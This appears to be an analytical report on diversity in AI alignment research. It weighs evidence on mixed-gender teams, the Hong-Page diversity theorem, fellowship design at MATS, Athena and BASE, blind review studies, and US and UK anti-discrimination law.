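The advantage of mixed-gender teams does not prove that adding a woman to an all-male team would improve its next paper. Yang and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between researchers, so the advantage is not simply due to better scientists joining mixed teams. But the same scientist may work on an ambitious project one year and a routine one the next. If the ambitious project needs more kinds of expertise, its team is more likely to include both men and women, and its paper is more likely to do well regardless of the team's gender mix.

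Mixed teams had more varied expertise, wider networks and members in more countries. When Yang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the mixed teams' advantage shrank but did not disappear. They describe their study as non-causal.

Large same-gender teams are also unusual. About 42% of the authors in the data were women, so if teams of six formed at random, only about 4% would be all male or all female. Such teams may differ from others in ways not recorded in the data.

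Even if the whole advantage were causal, the benefit to alignment would be modest. If researchers formed teams of four at random and women's share of the field rose from 10% to 28%, the proportion of mixed-gender teams would rise from about 34% to 73%. With the largest citation advantage that Yang and colleagues found, the field would then produce about 5% more highly cited papers. That gain would be worthwhile, but 5% is probably an overestimate, and citations are an imperfect measure of whether research makes AI safer.

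Experiments that assign people to teams would be more convincing. Yang and colleagues cite a few laboratory studies in which mixed-sex groups solved general problems better than single-sex groups with equivalent IQs, but they note that it is unclear how well such results apply to real workplaces.

### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known theoretical argument comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They model a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value *V*(*x*), and exactly one best solution, *x*\*. A problem-solver is a rule, *φ*, that starts from a solution *x* and returns one that is at least as good, so that *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*). The theorem also assumes that:

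- no solver reaches *x*\* from every starting point;
- for every solution except *x*\*, at least one solver can improve on it;
- one solver has a higher average score than any other.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
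|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ¼ | b | a | b |
| b | ½ | b | c | b |
| c | ¾ | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average score of 0.75 across the four starting points. The other two average about 0.69. A second copy of solver 1 adds nothing, because both copies get stuck at b. But solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d. Together they always reach the best solution and score 1.

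Hong and Page's theorem compares a large group of problem solvers drawn at random with an equally large group of the best solvers from an even larger random draw. If the numbers are large enough, the random group contains every type of solver while the other contains only copies of the best one, so the random group performs better.

Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial. With six types of solver, for example, a random group of 50 will almost certainly include all six, while the best 50 out of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the best type. The random group then has the best type plus five others, so it is no surprise that it does better. An employer cannot clone job applicants, so Thompson thinks the theorem has no bearing on whom to hire. She also found that the theorem needs an extra condition, such as that no two solutions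 have the same value.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms of Hong and Page's theorem "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether it is valid. A valid theorem can still be a poor guide to hiring if no real workplace meets its assumptions.

Hong and Page also ran simulations without an unlimited supply of clones. Solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, each using its own set of three step lengths. When one got stuck, the next took over. On average, a group of the ten best solvers reached a value of 92.6, while a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.5.

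Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Thompson had attributed such results to randomness because groups she chose for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity.

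Grim and colleagues raise a problem that matters more for fellowships. The values in the original simulation are random, so the "best" solvers on one problem are just lucky and are no more likely than others to do well on the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, some solvers did well on problem after problem, as real experts do, and groups of these experts typically beat more diverse groups.

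Fellowships choose people partly by their past work, which assumes that skill carries over from one project to the next. If that is right, alignment research is closer to the version of the model in which experts outperform a more diverse group. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does.

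Hong and Page define diversity as differences in how people represent and solve problems, so their theorem is not about gender or race. They think that background may influence how people approach problems, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Two men, one trained as a neuroscientist and the other as a mathematician, may approach a problem more differently than a man and a woman who both learned interpretability from ARENA.

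Recruiting from other disciplines would therefore apply Hong and Page's idea more directly. More than 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary. Their suggestions included cognitive psychology, game theory, law and philosophy.

### Shared mistakes about risk

BASE argues that Black researchers would be less likely to make the same mistakes as existing safety teams about how AI could cause harm, and gives this as one reason to recruit them.

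The statistical part of the argument is sound. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate a risk, that their errors average out to zero, and that each researcher's error has variance *σ*². If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the group's average estimate is

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

With a correlation of 0.5, ten researchers reduce the variance to 55% of one person's, and 100 researchers reduce it only to 50.5%. Ten equally competent researchers with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it to 37%. A small group with more independent views can do better than a much larger one whose views are more alike.

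BASE gives no evidence that recruiting Black researchers would lower the correlation. Its fellows learn from the same courses as many other newcomers and then work with established mentors, so they may pick up the field's assumptions along with its skills. A programme could keep some independence by asking fellows to write down their own view of the main risks before they start the reading.

Background is more likely to matter when it gives researchers knowledge that others lack. BASE wants fellows to look for failures that current tests miss because the tests rarely include the kinds of data involved. The Mexican hackathon team did this kind of work when it built a benchmark in regional Spanish, whose speakers are likely to notice such failures first. It is less clear why a researcher's race would affect an estimate of whether a model could learn to deceive its developers.

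The AE Studio survey is the only direct evidence on whether women and men in alignment think differently about the field. Women leaned slightly more than men towards coexistence with AI over control. They were also more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science or mathematics.

If seven of the 13 or so women in the sample agreed with a statement, the true rate among women in the field could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. A real difference of opinion between women and men would not show which group was right, but it would make it less likely that everyone was wrong in the same way.

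The survey also found little variety in politics and age. About 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as politically progressive and only four people as conservative, and most were under 30. A funder worried about shared mistakes would have as much reason to look for conservatives and older researchers as for women.

Most of the researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. Some of the variety that BASE wants may therefore already exist among people who keep quiet because they think they are in a minority. Regular anonymous surveys would be an easy way to reveal it.

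### Who should decide what safe AI means?

Even if alignment research succeeds, someone still has to choose which goals AI systems should pursue. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a company releases a system, and which failures are serious enough to test for. These decisions will affect people all over the world, most of whom have no say in them.

One response is that a wider group would make better decisions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's work this way to argue for a more open democracy. Romaniega replies that she misstates the theorem and that real politics does not meet its conditions. For example, voters often disagree about what a good outcome is, whereas all solvers in the model value solutions in the same way.

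The argument from legitimacy does not depend on resolving this dispute. People may have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if their involvement makes the decisions no better. This is a moral claim, so data on papers or citations cannot confirm or refute it. BASE's warning that Black people could gradually lose influence over their future comes close to this view.

A more varied group of researchers would be a poor substitute for public control. Nobody elects alignment researchers, and a woman who joins Anthropic has no mandate to speak for other women. Even if half of the roughly 600 technical researchers were women, the field would still consist mostly of highly educated people with an unusual interest in AI. Legislatures, regulators and public consultations can give far more people a say, including those who could never do the research.

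Legitimacy is therefore a better reason to widen participation in AI governance than in interpretability research. It has some force in technical work that requires moral judgements, such as what a test should count as harmful behaviour. It also adds to BASE's point about a safety treaty, because governments might be more willing to accept technical advice if some of it came from experts in their own countries.

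## Is it better to run separate programmes or to change the main fellowships?

Changing the main fellowships would probably do more than running separate programmes, because the main fellowships are much larger and pay better. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, while Athena had 13 in its only confirmed round. Separate programmes are most useful for reaching people who would not otherwise apply and for preparing them for a larger fellowship. If a fellowship like MATS wants to admit more women, wider recruitment looks more promising than blind review, because women who apply are already accepted at about the same rate as men.

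### The case for separate programmes

A restricted programme is open only to a named group, such as women or Black researchers, so its members are sure to have others from that group around them. A mixed fellowship cannot guarantee this. If 28% of fellows are women and all fellows work in random groups of four, a woman has a 37% chance of being the only woman in her group.

The best evidence on this question is the American trial in which women starting engineering degrees kept their sense of belonging if they had a female mentor. But the trial varied the mentor's gender and not the make-up of the group, so it is stronger evidence for recruiting more female mentors than for women-only cohorts.

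Restricted programmes may also reach people the main fellowships miss. BASE got a large response on LinkedIn, though it is unclear how many of its applicants would have applied to MATS anyway.

Wagner, one of BASE's founders, argues in an open letter that funding depends on personal introductions and on trust within a few universities and forums. He writes that fellowship selectors ask for a track record in a field that has hardly recruited from historically Black colleges, and that employers often take "culture fit" to mean knowing certain forum discussions. He thinks these practices could shut out Black applicants even if nobody were prejudiced.

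Wagner gives no figures, but one finding from MATS's admissions records fits his account. References from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference, according to MATS. They predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and other parts of the application explained most of that relationship. MATS's analysis still recommends pointing these references out to the mentors who choose fellows, which would probably favour applicants who already know someone in the field.

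A restricted programme can help with this directly, because its fellows finish with a mentor who can write them a reference. But Wagner's argument is at least as strong a reason to change how the main fellowships select people.

### The case against

Employers may assume that a separate programme for women or Black researchers has lower standards, and its fellows may come to doubt themselves. Nobody appears to have tested for this stigma in alignment. The women-only workshop for economists made participants more likely to hold tenured or tenure-track jobs, so any stigma there was smaller than the benefit. However, a two-day workshop is less prominent on a CV than a fellowship. BASE was selective in that it had far more applicants than places, but that doesn't show how strong the applicants were.

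Restricted programmes could also become a second tier with less access to senior researchers. Athena's first round had slightly more mentors per fellow than MATS did in summer 2026, but there is no published comparison of how senior the mentors were. The difference in pay is clearer, since Athena and BASE apparently paid no stipends.

Restricted programmes also lack MATS's reputation. *MATS Mentor Selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick fellows. An employer who respects the advisers has some reason to trust a fellow they have never met, but a new programme needs years to build that trust. Restricted programmes therefore work better as a step towards a main fellowship than as an alternative to one, and some of Athena's fellows went on to MATS.

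Restricted programmes can also be unfair to the people they exclude. A man with little money and no contacts may face more obstacles than a woman with friends at Anthropic, but only she can apply to Athena. He can still apply to MATS, and he loses little if Athena's mentors would not otherwise have supervised anyone. A programme could instead favour people who face specific obstacles, such as caring duties or a lack of contacts in the field. These are harder to verify than group membership, but selecting for them would not exclude him.

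In the comments on *Announcing Athena Women in AI Alignment Research*, one reader anticipated the objection that reducing AI risk should take priority over diversity. This objection is strongest when a restricted programme uses a mentor who would otherwise have supervised a more capable researcher, but how often that happens is unknown.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's research streams, each led by one or more mentors, used to review their own applicants. MATS centralised part of the review for cohort 9.0 and went further for cohort 10.0, in summer 2026. The new process had three stages:

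1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and suggested suitable streams for the others.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria. About 600 applicants with the highest scores went through.
3. These applicants applied to particular streams, whose mentors reviewed and ranked them. MATS then made about 120 offers.

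For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, the score in the second stage was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS based half of the mark for technical execution on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. Applicants kept their full mark for research skills if their experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, but MATS multiplied it by 0.85 if their experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant.

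If two applicants have identical marks, but one has directly relevant experience and the other comes from a distant field, the second applicant's total would be 20% lower. This could disadvantage newcomers of any gender, including many of the people BASE hopes to reach. The lower score would be justified if relevant experience leads to better research, but mentors had not yet evaluated the summer fellows when MATS posted its analysis in May.

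According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the score had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on a work test that Anthropic designed. Only 87 applicants took the test, and they had already passed a strict selection, so a real relationship would have been hard to see.

MATS calls the new review "partially-blinded", but does not seem to have published which details it hid or from whom. Any mentor who interviewed applicants would have learned most of those details anyway.

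It is too early to know whether the new process helped or harmed women. Compared with the three previous cohorts, the gap in pass rates moved 1.6 percentage points against women, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.7 points against them to 2.4 points in their favour. MATS also introduced a different coding test at the same time, and the number of applicants rose by 70%, so even a clear shift could not have been credited to the blinding. MATS expects a better comparison once cohorts 11.0 and 12.0 have gone through a centralised process too.

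### The coding test

MATS used a standard coding test from CodeSignal in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and how mentors later rated those who were.

| Cohort | Chance that someone who passed selection had outscored someone who did not | Correlation with mentors' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
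| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 |

A test unrelated to selection would give 50% in the middle column. The correlations cover 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. They average about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.06, so higher scores did not predict better performance among fellows.

The test could still be useful for the whole pool of applicants. Fellows had mostly scored well, which makes any relationship between scores and mentors' ratings harder to detect, and those with low scores presumably got in because of other strengths. The ratings are also a rough measure, since MATS found that mentors' marks on four criteria mostly reflected one overall impression. The test may therefore identify people who cannot code at all, but the evidence counts more strongly against using it to choose between competent applicants.

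Using a coding test score as a cutoff could exclude people for no gain. Suppose a fellowship sets the cutoff at a score that 20% of men reach, and women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, perhaps because fewer of them have practised this kind of test. Only about 13% of women would pass. If the scores do not predict research performance, the fellowship would pass about a third fewer women than it would at the men's rate, without choosing better fellows. MATS has not published coding scores by gender, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

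Selection tests in other fields have put some groups at a disadvantage. Mocanu (2024), in *Designing Gender Equity*, cites research on an American police entrance exam in which Black applicants did worse than white applicants, although scores did not predict job performance. She also cites a study that found women were more likely than men to skip questions when wrong answers lost marks, which lowered women's scores.

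Some of MATS's own results seem to favour the coding test. In cohort 10.0, MATS sent 14 applicants to the final stage because of their high coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 regular finalists with the lowest overall scores. MATS concludes that this route "added clear value". But a ranking shows only that mentors wanted these applicants, not that they did well afterwards. The comparison also favours the coding route, because its 14 applicants had an average overall score of 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 for all finalists in the track.

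MATS's analysis recommends dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight. Applicants to the empirical track in autumn 2026 took a different test, which involved judging the output of language models. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a successful applicant reports scoring 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, so a low score did not rule people out.

### Does blind review help?

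The best recent experiment, reported in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), randomly assigned 245 reviewers for a neuroscience conference either to see authors' names or not. Two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not scored each of the 657 submissions from 1 to 10, based on a short description and a two-page summary.

| Gap in average score | Names visible | Names hidden |
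|---|---|---|
| Non-students ahead of students | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Top-20 institutions ahead of lower-ranked ones | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Male applicants ahead of female applicants | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Male heads of research groups ahead of female ones | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Hiding names reduced the gaps by student status and institution, but had no significant effect on the gender gap. The student result was the strongest, but even that was borderline after Uchida corrected for testing four gaps.

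If only the reviewers who saw names had decided, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than others to have a paper accepted. With names hidden, the difference would have been 1 point. Blind review did not noticeably lower quality. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have selected had about as many citations as those the other reviewers would have selected.

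Blind review would have reduced the gap in acceptances for female applicants from 9 points to 3. That 6-point change has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect for women.

These results suggest that a fellowship should hide applicants' universities and career stage as well as their names. This could help able people from little-known universities, including many outside the main centres. Hiding these details is easy in essays and work tests, but a CV is not much use without the details that identify its owner. If a language model does the grading, the fellowship should hide them from it too, since it may have learned to favour famous institutions.

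### How selection methods affect who applies

How fair the selection looks may also affect whether people apply. Brazil's 1988 constitution led public employers to make hiring more impartial in several ways. Federal employers changed years before state employers, so Mocanu could compare hiring for the same occupations with and without the changes.

| Change to selection | Effect on the gap between men's and women's chances of being hired |
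|---|---|
| Made a written exam anonymous | Fell by about 33% |
| Added an anonymous written exam to an interview | Fell by about 35% |
| Replaced an interview with an anonymous written exam | Fell by about 41% |
| Made the written exam anonymous but kept the interview | No change on average |
| Made the written exam anonymous and dropped the interview | No change |

In these results, "interview" includes other unwritten tests, such as practical exams. Mocanu suggests that dropping interviews did not help because interviews also gave employers information about individual women, and without it evaluators relied more on their assumptions about women in general.

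MATS probably most resembles the employers who made the written exam anonymous but kept the interview. Women's chances improved there only when the exam counted for more. So hiding applicants' details at earlier stages may change little if mentors make the final choice after meeting them.

Across all the changes, women's application rate rose by about one percentage point relative to men's. The increase came from changes that made selection look fairer without adding steps. The jobs were in the civil service several decades ago, so the size of the effect may differ in alignment, but the result is a reason to keep applications short.

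MATS's application is long. The autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on it, including 20 to 25 on essays for nine streams and about four on tests. The essays and tests were due within about a week, while the applicant was also doing an internship. They now think 24 hours in total would have been enough, and recommend applying to three to five streams.

Even that is hard for someone with a full-time job and children. MATS could allow three weeks and limit the number of streams at almost no cost. In its analysis, MATS already recommends cutting one of the two parts of its research-taste test because they overlap.

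### Wider recruitment, pay and hours

If women had passed at the men's rate at MATS in summer 2026, five or six more of them would have met the mentors' standard. If women had made up 40% of applicants instead of 32%, with the same number of men, 182 more women would have applied, and about 13 of them would have passed at the women's actual rate. New applicants may be weaker than current ones, but the comparison suggests MATS would gain more from recruiting women than from correcting any bias in selection.

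For its summer 2023 cohort, MATS tried advertising more widely by posting on Twitter and getting a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* says that MATS expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but reports no large influx from these sources while applications were still open. BASE's response on LinkedIn suggests that who sends the message, and to whom, matters more than advertising in more places.

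Good pay makes it easier for people without savings to accept a place. MATS already pays well and covers housing, so the larger unmet cost for parents is probably childcare. Childcare grants of $5,000 each for ten fellows would cost $50,000, less than the total of three stipends at the rate MATS will pay from January 2027.

Part-time places would help people who cannot leave a job. A fellow who works 20 hours a week for 24 weeks puts in as much time as one who works full-time for 12. Meeting weekly for 24 weeks would take twice as much of the mentor's time, but meeting every two weeks would avoid this.

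Offering remote places would help people who cannot travel or get a visa, but remote fellows would miss much of the contact with peers that MATS alumni value. A fellowship could bring its remote fellows together for a week, as Athena does, and pay for their computing.

There seem to be no studies of how pay, hours or the option to take part remotely affect who applies to alignment fellowships. MATS could gather some evidence with little effort by asking people why they left an application unfinished or turned down an offer.

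### The law in the United States

The most relevant American ruling is the Eleventh Circuit's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless Fund, an investment firm, ran a contest that offered four winners $20,000 each, plus business tools and mentorship. Only businesses at least 51% owned by Black women could enter. A group that opposes racial preferences sued on behalf of three business owners who were not Black women.

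The case was about whether the contest violated Section 1981, a federal law that bars private parties from discriminating by race when they make contracts. Entrants gave Fearless Fund the right to use their ideas and names, and Fearless Fund had described the original rules as a contract. The court agreed that the contest was a contract. It found the contest "substantially likely" to violate Section 1981 and ordered it halted while the case continued. It also thought the constitutional right to free speech probably did not protect the contest.

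The panel was divided, and the ruling binds only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, according to Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024). The parties settled later that year, so there was no final judgment. Whether the same reasoning applies to a fellowship would depend on its location and its terms, including what fellows agree to in return for money or mentoring.

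Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination, but other laws do, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment and Title IX for education programmes that receive federal money. Organisers therefore need to know whether their fellowship counts as a job, a course or a grant. State laws can add limits.

Federal policy has become stricter since 2025. Executive Order 14173, signed by President Trump in January 2025, requires organisations with federal contracts or grants to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. A false certification can lead to heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. The order also directed agencies to identify possible targets for investigation, including foundations with at least $500 million in assets. This could make large donors more cautious even if they receive no federal money.

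In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. It listed scholarships reserved for one race as an example of an unlawful practice, and warned against choosing where to recruit mainly because of the racial make-up of a place or institution. Outreach can therefore also carry some legal risk, although the guidance is the department's view of the law and does not bind the courts.

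### The law in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, generally forbids treating someone worse because of their sex or race. Section 158 allows exceptions, known as positive action. An organisation can take positive action if it reasonably thinks that a group faces a disadvantage, has different needs or takes part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. The action must be a proportionate way to deal with the problem.

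This can cover targeted advertising, mentoring and training. A programme open only to one group is harder to justify than one that encourages that group to apply, because the organisers may have to explain why a less restrictive approach would not have worked.

The rule for hiring and promotion is narrower. Section 159 lets an employer favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over another who is equally qualified, but the employer cannot have a policy of routinely favouring that group. If a fellowship counts as employment, its organisers could use this rule to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but not to reserve places. A separate exception lets some charities limit their benefits to particular groups, but not to groups defined by skin colour.

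Organisers who rely on positive action need some evidence of the problem they want to address. They could point to the 2024 survey and MATS's admissions records for women in alignment. No comparable figures exist for Black researchers in the field, so organisers would have to collect their own or rely on data from AI and computing more generally.
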